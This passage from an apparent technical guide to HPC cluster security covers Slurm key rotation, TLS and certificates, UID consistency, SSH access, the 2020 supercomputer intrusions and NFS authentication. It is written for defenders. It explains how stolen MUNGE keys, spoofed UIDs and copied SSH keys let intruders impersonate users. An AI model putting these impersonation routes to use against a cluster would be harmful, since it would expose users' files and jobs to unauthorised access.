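The main reason to choose auth/slurm is that a site can change its key without draining the cluster. Version 24.05 introduced `slurm.jwks`, a file that can list several keys. Each has a unique identifier (`kid`), a secret value (`k`) longer than 16 bytes, and optionally an expiry time (`exp`). One key can be the default, which hosts use to make new credentials. Hosts can still use the other keys to check credentials that other hosts made.

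Simmons told Nielsen that the change consists of choosing a different default key and then running `scontrol reconfigure`, which makes Slurm's daemons reload their configuration. To avoid errors, every host must have the new key before any host starts using it, so the administrator distributes the file at least twice. The table shows a change from key A to key B on Tuesday 12 January 2027.

| Time (UTC) | Contents of `slurm.jwks` | Key for new credentials | Keys that hosts accept |
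|---|---|---|---|
| Before 09:00 | A (default) | A | A |
| 09:00–10:00, first rollout | A (default), B | A | A everywhere, B on hosts that have reloaded |
| 10:00–11:00, checks | A (default), B | A | A and B |
| 11:00–11:30, second rollout | A (expires 12:00), B (default) | A or B, depending on the host | A and B |
| 11:30–12:00, overlap | A (expires 12:00), B (default) | B | A and B |
| From 12:00 | A (expired), B (default) | B | B |
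| Next day, cleanup | B (default) | B | B |

Between 10:00 and 11:00, the administrator confirms that all 516 hosts have the new file and have loaded it. slurmdbd and the sackd services on the login nodes need particular attention, because an administrator may assume that a command sent to the controller and compute nodes also reaches them. From 11:00 onward, any host that missed the first rollout rejects every message signed with B.

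Key A must stay valid until the last credential made with it has expired. If the second rollout takes 30 minutes, credentials last no more than 5 minutes, and clocks differ by up to 1 minute, the minimum overlap is

30 + 5 + 1 = 36 minutes.

An expiry at 12:00 allows 60. In the file, that time is written as 1799755200, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For a routine change, an administrator can set the expiry a day or two later in case some hosts are slow to update. If someone may have stolen A, a short overlap is better because the thief can use A until it expires.

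Nodes switched off for repair on 12 January will come back with the old key file. They need the new one before they rejoin the cluster, and so does the disk image from which compute nodes boot. A new key will not stop an intruder who still has root on a host, because the first rollout also delivers key B to that host.

The sample file in SchedMD's documentation contains working values for `k`, so a site that copies it unchanged is using keys that anyone can read on the web. In some versions from 25.05.0 onward, commands that contacted the controller during a reconfigure could hang indefinitely with auth/slurm. Garey lists the fix in *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.5*, and a site should have that fix before it changes keys on a busy cluster.

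### What TLS protects

Slurm 25.05 added optional encryption for all of its own traffic (Auble and Wickberg, 2025, *Slurm Community Birds-of-a-Feather*). It uses TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, through Amazon's s2n-tls library.

SchedMD's *TLS* describes the certificates this needs. A certificate links a public key to a name and is signed by a certificate authority (CA). All hosts have a copy of the CA's own certificate, which is not secret. slurmctld, slurmdbd and slurmrestd (an optional service that takes requests from web applications) each need their own certificate and private key. slurmd and sackd need them too, but can obtain them automatically.

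`srun` is a special case because it opens ports to receive a job's output but runs as an ordinary user, who can't read the daemons' private keys. It creates a temporary self-signed certificate and sends it to the other programs over an existing TLS connection. When those programs connect back, they trust only that certificate. This is a stronger check than a CA signature because it identifies one particular `srun`.

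Encryption prevents people on the network from copying credentials in transit and reusing them on other hosts. It also hides job scripts and environment variables, where users often put passwords for outside services.

It would be natural to expect that node 37's certificate also limits what node 37 may claim. The source code of the TLS plugin, SchedMD's *tls_s2n.c*, shows otherwise:

- **A client doesn't need a certificate.** The server requests one and checks it if the client sends it, but otherwise continues without. Commands such as `sbatch` depend on this, since users have no certificates.
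- **The name on a certificate doesn't matter.** The function that should compare it with the name of the host always reports a match. Any certificate that the CA has signed will pass, so the plugin doesn't distinguish node 37's certificate from the controller's.
- **The plugin doesn't handle UIDs.** It records only whether the client presented a valid certificate. The UID in a request still comes from MUNGE or auth/slurm.

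A stolen MUNGE key is therefore just as useful on a cluster with TLS. The holder can connect without a certificate and send a forged credential over the encrypted connection. To stop this, Slurm would need a rule such as "accept UID 0 only from a connection that used the controller's certificate", but SchedMD documents no such setting.

### Issuing certificates with certmgr

Creating 512 certificates by hand is tedious, so Slurm includes a plugin interface called certmgr that does it through scripts the site supplies. SchedMD's *TLS Certificate Manager* gives the sequence:

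1. The administrator creates a random token for each node, stores it on that node, and adds it to a list on the controller's host.
2. When slurmd starts, it creates a certificate signing request, which contains the node's public key and name, and sends it to slurmctld with the token.
3. slurmctld runs a script that checks the token.
4. If the token is valid, slurmctld runs a second script, which signs the request with the CA's private key.
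5. slurmd saves the certificate. It doesn't process requests from other programs until it has one.

In SchedMD's example, the CA's private key is stored on the controller's host and owned by Slurm's account, which the documentation warns against in production. Anyone who obtains that key can issue certificates in any name. A safer signing script would pass the request to a separate machine.

The example script for checking tokens also needs correcting before use. It reads the token from its first argument, but according to SchedMD's *certmgr_script.c*, slurmctld passes the node's name first and the token second. The script also looks for the token anywhere in the list without checking which node it belongs to. A correct script would compare the complete token with the one stored for that node.

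The signing script receives only the signing request, so it can't check whether the name in the request belongs to the node whose token slurmctld has just accepted. This makes little difference as long as Slurm ignores the names on certificates, but it would matter to a site that wanted to use the same certificates for another service.

Since Slurm 25.05.0, a node can renew its certificate by connecting with its current one, without resending the token it used to get its first certificate. The site can therefore make each token single-use, so a copy is useless once the token has been used. However, deleting a compromised node's token doesn't shut the node out, because it can keep renewing until its certificate expires or the site changes its CA.

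### The PMIx failure at Manitoba

TLS in Slurm is still fairly new, and early users had problems with it. SchedMD's *Slurm versions 25.05.1 and 24.11.6 are now available* mentions fixes for "many issues" in the certificate manager. According to Wickberg's *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.3* (2026), the controller could still crash in February 2026 when a site combined TLS with an option for faster replies.

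In September 2025, Shamov (2025) reported in *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together?* that MPI jobs no longer started across several nodes after the University of Manitoba upgraded to Slurm 25.05 and turned on TLS. The jobs failed when launched by `srun` with PMIx, an interface through which ranks get each other's addresses at launch, but started with the older PMI2 interface or with `mpirun`, MPI's own launch command.

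The immediate cause, according to the log, was that slurmstepd rejected another program's certificate as untrusted. The PMIx messages between nodes then failed until they reached their retry limit. It is less clear why slurmstepd didn't trust the certificate. Another list member, Brian Andrus, suggested adding the site's CA to the operating system's list of trusted authorities on every node. Shamov agreed to try it, but the discussion ends without a result. In the more recent source code of SchedMD's TLS plugin, Slurm reads the operating system's list only if the administrator sets `load_system_certificates`, so Andrus's suggestion might have no effect in that version without this setting.

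A site shouldn't assume that TLS works until it has launched a job across at least two nodes with `srun` and PMIx. A test with PMI2 or `mpirun` would have passed at Manitoba.

Shamov also found that the controller needed four times as much memory and processor capacity as under version 24.11. That may have little to do with encryption. Mick Timony of Harvard Medical School pointed out that version 25.05 had also changed the default number of threads the controller starts. Nobody in the discussion measured the two effects separately.

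### JSON Web Tokens for clients

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a signed text that contains a user's identity and an expiry time. Slurm can accept these tokens alongside its main authentication method through the `AuthAltType` setting. SchedMD limits them to client-to-server communication, so they can't replace the shared key between the controller and the compute nodes.

Tokens are most useful for machines that should never hold the cluster key, such as a web portal that submits jobs for its users. The portal sends a token with each request. When Slurm issues the tokens itself, only the controller and accounting hosts need the signing key, so there are 2 copies of it, compared with 516 of the cluster key. A site can also accept tokens from an outside login service, and then Slurm needs only that service's public key.

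Anyone who copies a token can act as its user until it expires. Short token lifetimes reduce this risk, as does encrypting the connection the portal uses to send the token.

### Recent and upcoming versions

SchedMD publishes a major version every six months and supports each for 18 months, so every version still in support in December 2026 includes auth/slurm, `slurm.jwks` and TLS. None of the announced changes would give each host its own key for making credentials. Jacobsen's *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (2026) describes plans for versions 26.05 and 26.11 that concern memory limits, network layouts and scheduling, among other things. The main publicised addition in 26.11 is a set of plugins for scheduling shared equipment such as quantum processors. IQM (2026), which makes quantum computers, and NVIDIA's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins*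 (2026) both describe these plugins.

Since 25.11, slurmctld has also supplied monitoring data over HTTP on its usual port, which adds a service to the inventory. Auble and Wickberg note that this is on by default, and Jacobsen says optional authentication was added only in 26.05. Sites that don't use the HTTP service can turn it off with the `disable_http` setting.

Sites running older versions may need more than one upgrade. A development copy of SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 26.05*, which already covers the next version, lists 25.05 as the oldest version from which a site can upgrade directly to 26.11.

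## User accounts and SSH access across nodes

MUNGE and auth/slurm can show that a request came from UID 20417, but not that 20417 is the same person on every machine. That depends on how each host's account list maps usernames to UIDs. According to SchedMD, both methods assume that the sending and receiving hosts have matching users and groups. The setup steps in SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* therefore begin with synchronizing clocks, UIDs and GIDs across the cluster, before installing MUNGE.

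### Why every node needs the same numbers

Slurm, NFS and some MPI launchers pass on a user's identity as a number. ParaStation MPI starts remote processes from user and group IDs alone, so it needs the same IDs across the whole cluster, as ParTec explains in *Homogeneous user ID space*.

In the example cluster, the 516 hosts that hold the MUNGE key also need matching accounts. Administrators usually arrange this in one of two ways.

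The first is a central directory that each host queries over LDAP (Lightweight Directory Access Protocol). A client on the host, such as SSSD (System Security Services Daemon), looks up accounts and caches them locally. Canonical's *How to deploy an identity provider* describes this arrangement for login and compute nodes.

The second is to copy the account files to every node. Warewulf, which supplies compute nodes with their operating system images, has a feature for this on clusters without a directory service. Warewulf's *Syncuser* describes one part that writes the server's UIDs and GIDs into the image and corrects file ownership there, and another that merges the accounts from the image and the server on each node.

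A directory is easier to keep up to date because the administrator changes an account in one place, but every host then trusts the directory. Anyone who can edit it, or impersonate it to a host that doesn't check its certificate, can assign one user's ID to another user's name. Copying account files to each node avoids this dependence, but a node that was off during a change may come back with an old version.

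### Mismatched and reused UIDs

Suppose the researcher has UID 20417 and a colleague has 20533, but an old account file on compute node 37 has the two numbers swapped.

| Account | UID on the other hosts | UID on node 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 20417 | 20533 |
| Colleague | 20533 | 20417 |

The researcher's job runs on node 37 under UID 20417, the UID in its job credential. Her files open normally because the file server compares only numeric IDs. The main visible sign of trouble is her colleague's name beside the job in the node's process list.

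The colleague then logs in to node 37 with his password. The node looks up his name, finds the researcher's UID, 20417, and starts his session under it. He can now read and change her files on the file server. If he requests a MUNGE credential on the node, it will contain her UID, so Slurm will let him cancel her jobs. He needs no stolen secret to do this and may not notice that he is using her UID. An administrator can find such errors by looking up the same accounts on every host and comparing the results.

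Reusing a UID causes similar trouble even when UIDs are consistent across all hosts. Suppose the researcher leaves, the administrator deletes her account, and a new employee later gets UID 20417. The new employee then owns any files she left in a shared project directory, along with any the site later restores from her backups. The simplest solution is never to reuse a UID. Linux stores UIDs as 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion of them and no cluster is likely to run out.

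Changing an existing user's UID also takes care. In a 2017 support ticket, an administrator changed a UID and copied the new account file to all nodes, but Slurm then refused the user's jobs. SchedMD replied that slurmctld needs a restart after such a change. An administrator also has to change the ownership of the user's existing files to the new UID.

### What `use_client_ids` changes

The Slurm controller normally takes the UID from a credential and looks up the username and groups through its own operating system, often using LDAP. Sites that use auth/slurm can set `use_client_ids` instead. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, Slurm can then authenticate users without relying on account information from LDAP or the operating system.

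*Slurm Community BoF* (Wickberg and Auble, 2023) explains that the login node can supply the username, UID, GID and groups with each job, so the controller can run without LDAP. MUNGE's protocol is too limited to support this.

In return, the site has to trust its login nodes, and every other host that holds the Slurm key, to report group memberships correctly. An intruder with the key could probably use this option to add groups that a user doesn't belong to. Deleting someone from the directory may not be enough if a login node still has the account cached. As a separate check, an administrator can set Slurm to require an association, meaning an entry for the user in the accounting database, before it accepts a job.

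The option doesn't make UIDs uniform. If the two login nodes gave the researcher different UIDs, the file server would treat her as two people. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* describes a similar option for JWTs, `use_jwt_client_ids`. With that option, the site trusts the service that signs the tokens to supply the right UID.

Slurm can also pass account data to the compute nodes through SchedMD's optional *nss_slurm* component. Processes in a job step get the user's name, home directory and groups from slurmstepd, which prevents thousands of simultaneous LDAP lookups when a large job starts. *nss_slurm* works only inside a job step, so compute nodes still need LDAP or copied files for SSH logins.

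### How SSH spreads access

SSH logins do not go through Slurm's authentication. In *pam_slurm_adopt not working for all users*, Bennett (2021) expected MUNGE to let users log in to the nodes where their jobs were running. Other administrators on the Slurm mailing list explained that sshd, the SSH service on each node, authenticates users itself and has no connection to MUNGE.

**Keys in home directories.** With key-based login, the user keeps a private key, and the matching public key goes in the `authorized_keys` file in the user's home directory on the destination. If all nodes share the home directories, adding one public key to that file lets the holder of the matching private key log in to the account on all 514 login and compute nodes.

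Many clusters automatically create a key pair for each user and store the private key, without a passphrase, in the same home directory. A passphrase encrypts the key file, so a thief can't use a stolen copy without guessing the passphrase. Bennett found that every user who had moved over from an older cluster already had such a pair. Michael Jennings of Los Alamos National Laboratory warned on the list that a user could copy the unencrypted key to a campus machine where many people have root, and any of them could then log in to the cluster as that user.

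Lloyd Brown of Brigham Young University reduces this risk by having login nodes accept keys only from addresses inside the cluster. Users connecting from outside need a second factor, and network rules block direct outside connections to the other nodes. A stolen key is then useless from a campus machine, but an intruder already on a node can still use it.

With **host-based authentication**, the user needs no key, so there is no private key in her home directory for an intruder to copy. The node where she is logged in proves its identity with a host key and sends her username, which the destination accepts if that node is on its list of trusted hosts. Jennings recommends this method and uses it on all of Los Alamos's clusters.

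However, the destination relies on the other machine to identify the user, so root on a trusted host can log in to the other nodes as any ordinary user. Jennings also boots all nodes of the same type from one image with the same set of credentials, so anyone who copied one host key could impersonate any of them. A safer setup for the example cluster would trust only the 2 login nodes, not the 512 compute nodes. Parallel programs that start their ranks over SSH would then need `srun` or another launcher.

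**Agent forwarding.** An SSH agent is a program on the user's laptop that holds her unlocked private key and signs login requests with it. If she forwards the agent to a login node, she can log in from there to another system without copying the key. Anyone with root access on the login node can't read the key through the agent, but can use it to sign other logins while she stays connected. A jump connection (`ProxyJump` in OpenSSH) avoids this risk because the intermediate host only relays encrypted traffic, and the laptop authenticates directly to the final destination.

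### The 2020 intrusions

In May 2020, European centres shut down their supercomputers because of intrusions. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (Buchmüller, 2020) dates many of these to between November 2019 and March 2020. The attackers logged in over SSH with stolen credentials. On most systems they installed a backdoor that gave an ordinary user a root shell.

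The attackers took private keys and passwords, including passwords that users had written into configuration files. They could immediately use keys that had no passphrase. Investigators found signs that the attackers had tried to crack the passphrases on others.

Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives a first-hand account from the University of Bath, where he led the response. Experienced researchers often have accounts at several centres, which the attackers used to move between centres. Two ordinary SSH files helped them. `known_hosts` lists the systems a user has visited, and `config` can contain the username and key for each one. Davenport reports strong evidence that the attack was in Germany before it reached the UK, where it probably entered through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

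Bath's team heard about the attack on ARCHER late on 11 May. The next day the team found that one account had onward access to Bath's cluster, Balena, and it blocked outgoing connections. On 13 May the team concluded that intruders had got into Balena, so it took the cluster offline. Each user's Balena password was also their password for other university services, so people who had used Balena during the attack had to change their main university password.

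The shutdowns lasted from just over a week to about a month. In the table, the dates for ARCHER come from SecurityWeek and Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*, those for Balena from Davenport, and those for Karlsruhe from Buchmüller and Raffeiner (2020), in *bwHPC Newsletter*.

| System | Unavailable to users | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, University of Edinburgh | 11 to 21 May 2020 | 10 days |
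| Balena, University of Bath | 13 to 22 May 2020 | 9 days |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Mid-May to mid-June 2020 | 1 month |

Jobs already in ARCHER's queue continued to run while users could not log in. At the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, users were still waiting on 4 June to retrieve their results online, according to LRZ (2020). According to HLRS's *Password change*, the centre in Stuttgart made all users replace their passwords and SSH keys by 3 June.

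The motive is still unclear. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the European Grid Infrastructure's incident response team blamed a group that wanted processor time to mine cryptocurrency. The University of Edinburgh denied that its incident was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* describes what appear to be two groups of attacks, only one of which installed mining software. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage.

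When Bath's team put Balena back into service, it still didn't know how the attackers had become root, so it couldn't be sure that its updates had closed the hole. New passwords and keys stopped the attackers from logging in with the old ones, but would not have kept them from using a backdoor that the team had missed.

### Multi-factor login and short-lived certificates

After the attacks, ARCHER required both a password and an SSH key with a passphrase. The passphrase rule is hard to enforce because, as Davenport points out, an administrator has only the user's public key and can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase.

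A one-time code from a phone or hardware device doesn't have this problem, because the cluster checks it directly. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record a discussion of the idea among UK research software engineers two weeks after the attacks. Some asked whether a second factor was excessive and would hold up research. Others thought it a reasonable way to stop attackers moving between systems, and US centres already used it widely. The main practical difficulty is that nobody is there to type a code when programs transfer data or submit jobs automatically.

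The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) has separate rules for interactive and automated use of SSH keys. For interactive work, users must also enter a one-time code, at most once an hour. Automated programs can use a key without a code, but KIT restricts each such key to a single command that its operations team has approved. Someone who steals such a key could still run that command, so the team should not approve one that opens a shell or accepts arbitrary file paths.

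Short-lived SSH certificates limit how long a stolen key works. A certificate authority checks the user's identity and signs her public key together with her account name and an expiry time. An unprotected private key stolen in November 2019 would still have worked in May 2020 unless its owner had replaced it. With a 12-hour certificate, the thief would have had at most 12 hours to log in.

The site also has to turn off ordinary `authorized_keys` files, or an intruder can add a permanent key during those 12 hours. Expiry prevents new logins but normally doesn't end open sessions. The authority's private key needs strong protection, as it does with TLS certificates.

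### Admitting users only where they have a job

Most users need SSH access to a compute node only while their job is running there. `pam_slurm` and `pam_slurm_adopt` enforce this through PAM, the Linux system of login modules. After sshd authenticates a user, the module refuses her access unless she has a job on that node. `pam_slurm_adopt` also places her session inside the job, so that Slurm can apply the job's limits to the session and end it when the job ends.

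In Bennett's test, the module worked as intended. He could log in to node g003, where he had a job, but not to g004, even though his key was valid. While the researcher's 16-node job is running, the module limits someone with her key to those 16 compute nodes instead of all 512.

Even with this restriction, an intruder with her account can submit another job and enter the nodes it receives, although Slurm will record the job. If the compute nodes trust each other through host-based authentication, someone with root on node 37 can log in to node 12 as any user who has a job there.

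A site can also block all user SSH connections to compute nodes. Tina Friedrich of the University of Oxford tells users to use `srun` to open a session inside their job instead. Since Slurm 20.11, this may need the `--overlap` option, because without it the session can wait indefinitely for processors the job is already using.

### Private user groups

Linux also grants access by group, so a shared default group can expose one user's files to many others. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives each user a private default group with no other members. Prout and colleagues also describe making root the owner of the top level of each home directory, so users can't open it to others by mistake. In the setup they describe, users share files through project groups, and a designated data steward approves each group's members.

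Using private groups makes it harder for an intruder in one account to collect keys and passwords from other people's directories. It also adds paperwork, which some users find bureaucratic. Private groups don't protect against root, and their GIDs have to match across the cluster, as UIDs do.

### The Isambard login design

The UK's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, combines several of these remedies. The 2020 attacks had also affected an earlier Isambard system, which its operators took offline although they found no evidence of a break-in. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, describe how a user now reaches a login node:

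1. A project leader invites the user to a project.
2. The user runs a small program on her laptop, which sends her SSH public key and opens a login page.
3. She logs in through her university using MyAccessID, a service that connects institutions' login systems. People whose employers don't belong to it use a separate identity service.
4. The Isambard portal checks that she belongs to an active project.
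5. A certificate authority signs her public key. The certificate lists her Linux account for each project and expires after a short time.
6. She connects through a jump host, which relays the connection to the login node.

A user loses access when she leaves her university or when her project ends. Operators can also cut off a suspicious user at the jump host without waiting for the certificate to expire. Administrators have separate accounts, hardware keys and a separate management network.

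A thief with a private key stolen from another centre could not log in to Isambard without a current certificate. Someone who controls the user's laptop could still use her certificate until it expires.

Each user has a separate Linux account for every project. A researcher in two projects might have UID 31001 in one and 31002 in the other. Malicious code running in a job for the first project then can't read the second account's private files. The drawback is that the site has more UIDs to manage and has to track which ones belong to the same person.

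The university login and the certificate authenticate the researcher before the session starts, and the researcher's programs then run under an ordinary UID. SchedMD explains in its guidance on JSON Web Tokens that once a job is in Slurm, it relies on MUNGE or auth/slurm, however the user logged in. The certificate doesn't stop an intruder who becomes root on the login node from starting programs under UID 31001 or 31002.

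Isambard also offers Jupyter notebooks in a web browser. A program on the login node checks the user's token and starts a session on a compute node, which also runs under a Linux account. Alam and colleagues say encryption is still uncommon on high-performance networks and parallel file systems, partly because of concerns about speed. In 2024 they were still working on encryption and the separation of users within the supercomputer.

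## User IDs in NFS and other shared file systems

The file server identifies users by the numeric IDs that each node puts in its requests, no matter how carefully the site authenticates those users at login. Under AUTH_SYS, the server cannot verify those IDs.

### One AUTH_SYS request

Suppose a chemist has UID 1042 and keeps a file named `results.csv` in her home directory. Its permissions let only her read and change it. A program she runs on compute node 37 opens the file.

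The kernel on node 37 has the program's UID. Its NFS client, the part that communicates with the file server, puts the chemist's identity in a remote procedure call (RPC), the type of message that NFS uses. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* (RFC 9289), a 2022 internet standard by Myklebust and Lever, lists what that identity consists of.

| Field | Value in this request | What the server does with it |
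|---|---|---|
| Machine name, up to 255 characters | `node37` | Usually ignores it |
| UID | 1042 | Compares it with the file's owner |
| Primary GID | 1042 | Compares it with the file's group |
| Up to 16 more GIDs | The chemist's project groups | Compares them with the file's group |

The server looks up `results.csv` and finds that UID 1042 owns it. The UID in the request matches, so the owner's permissions apply and the server returns the data. If the researcher with UID 20417 tried to open the file, the UIDs would not match and the server would refuse the request.

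No field contains a signature or any other evidence of the sender's identity. The machine name doesn't have to match the sender's real name or stay the same between requests. Root on node 37 can start a program under UID 1042, and the node's unmodified NFS client will send that number. In the server's records, the program's requests will look like the chemist reading her own file.

False group IDs (GIDs) work the same way. Linux file servers have an option to ignore the GIDs in a request and look up the user's groups themselves. This stops a node from adding the chemist to a group she doesn't belong to, and also removes the limit of 16 extra groups. The server still has to accept the UID in the request, because it uses that UID to look up the groups.

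### What root squash stops

Most administrators know that root on a client machine could be dangerous to a file server, and root squash is the standard defense. By default, the server replaces UID 0 with an anonymous UID, normally 65534, according to *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for the file server's settings. The table shows what happens when root on node 37 tries to read the chemist's file.

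| UID in the request | UID that the server uses | Can the sender read `results.csv`? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with root squash | 65534 | No |
| 0, without root squash | 0 | Yes |
| 1042, with root squash | 1042 | Yes |

Root squash therefore protects files that belong to root, such as system files on the server, but not users' private files. According to the manual page, it also leaves other sensitive identities unchanged, such as the user `bin` and the group `staff`.

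Some clusters turn root squash off, which the manual page describes as mainly useful for diskless machines. Many compute nodes fit this description because they load their operating system over the network. If these nodes can write to the directory that holds their system files, root on one node can change the software that all the others run, so the server should export that directory read-only.

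The opposite setting, `all_squash`, treats every user as anonymous. It suits a public dataset that everyone on the cluster may read, because users gain nothing by presenting a false UID. It doesn't work for home directories, where the server has to distinguish between users.

In the June 2026 draft of the new NFS security rules, Noveck says that excluding root probably isn't enough in most environments. It would help more if a server could exclude several sensitive users, or accept only one user or group from a given machine. The Linux manual page lists no such setting, and its mapping options cover only root or all users.

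### Export lists and privileged ports

The server also restricts which machines may connect. An administrator lists them in the export table by name, network address range or group. In the example cluster the list should contain 514 machines, but a single range covering the whole private network is easier to write. The server then also accepts the accounting host, a technician's laptop, and anything else with an address in that range.

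Even a precise list of addresses relies on the network to ensure that each address belongs to the right machine. If node 212 is off for repair, another machine on the same network could take its address and send requests in its place. Noveck considers source address checks easy to defeat.

If an administrator exports only part of a file system, Linux by default doesn't check that each request stays inside that part. Directories with different access rules should therefore be on separate file systems.

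The Linux server also by default refuses AUTH_SYS requests from ports numbered 1024 or above, and normally only root can open the lower, privileged ports. The chemist's programs can still use her files because the kernel makes the connection for them. But the server refuses requests from an ordinary user's program that contacts it directly and claims someone else's UID.

The port check works only if root on every permitted machine is trustworthy. In May 2025 the Linux developer Jeff Layton proposed turning it off by default, arguing that anyone can be root on their own laptop. Brown (2025), in *Re: exportfs: make "insecure" the default for all exports*, asked who would export a file system to a laptop, and objected that the change would break configurations that worked well. Another developer, Thomas Haynes, pointed out that a server with connections to thousands of others can run out of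 low-numbered ports. Brown replied that such sites could turn the check off themselves.

In April 2024, *nfs: Default to nfs_reserved_port_only="YES"* (markj, 2024) proposed the reverse for FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. It made the check the default because the check "slightly raises the bar" for someone with network access. The check is more effective on a cluster, where hundreds of people have ordinary accounts and only the administrators are supposed to be root. It has no drawback unless the cluster runs short of ports, so a cluster should otherwise keep it.

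### Kerberos

Kerberos lets the file server authenticate the user as well as the machine. It relies on a central server that knows every user's password, or a key derived from it, and issues tickets, which are encrypted messages that prove an identity for a limited time. When the chemist uses it with NFS, the following happens:

1. She logs in with her password, and the login node obtains a ticket from the Kerberos server. For the next few hours this ticket takes the place of her password.
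2. When she opens a file, the node uses the ticket to request another one that is valid only for the file server.
3. The node presents the second ticket to the file server, and the two agree on a session key.
4. The node uses that key to add an integrity check to the header of each request.
5. The file server verifies the check, takes her name from the ticket and looks up the UID that belongs to it.

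Root on node 37 can still start a program under UID 1042, but the program has no ticket for the chemist, so the server won't treat its requests as hers.

NFS offers three levels of protection. With `krb5`, the server authenticates the user, but the file data crosses the network unprotected. `krb5i` adds an integrity check, so both sides reject data altered in transit. `krb5p` also encrypts the data, although Myklebust and Lever note that parts of each message header stay readable.

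The administrator has to remove AUTH_SYS, which Linux calls `sys`, from the export's list of permitted modes. If the list contains both `krb5` and `sys`, an intruder can choose `sys`. The table that links names to UIDs also needs protection. Noveck points out that an attacker who can change it can give an authenticated user access to someone else's files.

The main weakness is that a node needs the chemist's ticket to work on her behalf. TU Delft's *Kerberos*, a guide for users of the university's computers, shows the ticket stored as a file in the node's temporary directory. Root can read that file and act as the chemist until the ticket expires. So if she is logged in to one login node and has a job on 16 compute nodes, root on any of those 17 machines can reach her files. Under AUTH_SYS, root on any of 514 machines can do so, including those she has never used.

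An attacker with root on the login node may also be able to record her password as she types it, which would be more useful to the attacker than a ticket.

### RPC-with-TLS

Myklebust and Lever say AUTH_SYS is still common partly because Kerberos takes a lot of work to set up. Each client machine needs its own key, even if it exists only briefly. Their standard instead runs NFS over TLS, so a site can encrypt the traffic without changing how it identifies users.

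The client opens a connection and sends an empty request to check whether the server supports TLS. If the server replies that it does, they encrypt the connection with TLS 1.3 or later. All further requests go through it, including AUTH_SYS requests, whose fields are unchanged.

The server always has a certificate, which protects clients from a false server. Client certificates are optional, but requiring them matters more than the encryption. Without them, the server accepts an encrypted connection from a machine it cannot identify, and that machine can claim to be UID 1042. Myklebust and Lever say this is better than unencrypted AUTH_SYS but "leaves a critical security exposure," and they recommend mutual TLS instead.

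Noveck's draft is stricter. It says that a server must not accept AUTH_SYS requests from unknown or unauthenticated clients, and that the server's operator is responsible for deciding whether to trust a known client to identify its users.

The Linux default doesn't meet this standard. If an administrator turns on TLS but doesn't set the `xprtsec` option for an export, the server accepts connections with mutual TLS, TLS without a client certificate, or no TLS. Only `xprtsec=mtls` makes client certificates compulsory. The nodes also need to require TLS, because a node's initial check for TLS support is unencrypted. An attacker between a node and the server can change the reply so that the server appears not to support TLS, and a node that doesn't require TLS may then continue without it.

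NetApp's storage servers have a similar setting. It applies in addition to the export list, so a machine needs both a permitted address and a trusted certificate.

Each node should have its own certificate. If all 512 compute nodes start from one disk image that contains a single certificate and private key, the server can't tell them apart, and the administrator can't shut out one compromised node without shutting out the rest. Root on a node can normally read its private key. Someone who copies the key can impersonate the node from another machine until the site revokes the certificate, although the export list may block that machine.

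Mutual TLS doesn't limit which UIDs an enrolled node may claim. Macklem and Lever (2026), in *Remote Procedure Call Identity Squashing via x.509 Certificate Fields*, propose adding a limit by putting a user's identity in the certificate. The server would apply that identity to every request on the connection, whatever UID the request contained. If a machine with a certificate for UID 20417 sent a request as UID 1042, the server would still treat it as coming from 20417.

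The proposal suits a laptop, virtual machine or container used by only one person. Compute nodes run jobs for many people, so a permanent certificate for one user wouldn't suit them. FreeBSD has implemented the version that identifies users by name. A server that doesn't support the proposal ignores the extra field and accepts the UID in the request, so the certificate gives no protection there.

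### Who can still read the chemist's file

The table compares these methods using `results.csv`. In each row, the server permits only the named method, and root squash is on. An enrolled node is one the site has set up as a client, with a certificate if the method needs one.

| Method | Eavesdropper on the network | Unenrolled machine | Root on an enrolled node without her ticket | Root on a node that holds her ticket |
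|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTH_SYS | Yes, when the file crosses the network | Yes, with a permitted address | Yes | Yes, and needs no ticket |
| `krb5` or `krb5i` | Yes, when the file crosses the network | No | No | Yes, until the ticket expires |
| `krb5p` | No | No | No | Yes, until the ticket expires |
| AUTH_SYS over TLS, no client certificates | No | Yes, with a permitted address | Yes | Yes, and needs no ticket |
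| AUTH_SYS over mutual TLS | No | No | Yes | Yes, and needs no ticket |
| `krb5` over mutual TLS | No | No | No | Yes, until the ticket expires |

No method protects the chemist from root on a node where she is working. Root there can also read the file from her program's memory after the server has sent it.

Mutual TLS is enough if the main worry is an unknown machine on the network, but only Kerberos prevents an intruder who becomes root on one compute node from reading the files of users who have no ticket on that node.

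### What the protection costs

Published measurements vary widely. Red Hat's *Performance issues on the NFS client with sec=krb\* and nconnect>1* reports a test that wrote a single file of about 52 GB to a NetApp server. The figures below are for NFS version 4.1. The last column shows the same test with `nconnect=4`, which spreads the traffic over four connections.

| Mode | Speed with one connection | Change from AUTH_SYS | Speed with four connections |
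|---|---|---|---|
| AUTH_SYS | 871 MB/s | – | 1,100 MB/s |
| `krb5` | 869 MB/s | None to speak of | 323 MB/s |
| `krb5i` | 409 MB/s | 53% slower | 327 MB/s |
| `krb5p` | 349 MB/s | 60% slower | 422 MB/s |

With one connection, authenticating the user barely slowed the write, but protecting the data more than halved the speed. The file took about a minute to write with `krb5` and two and a half minutes with `krb5p`. Under NFS version 4.2, `krb5p` was even slower, at 262 MB/s.

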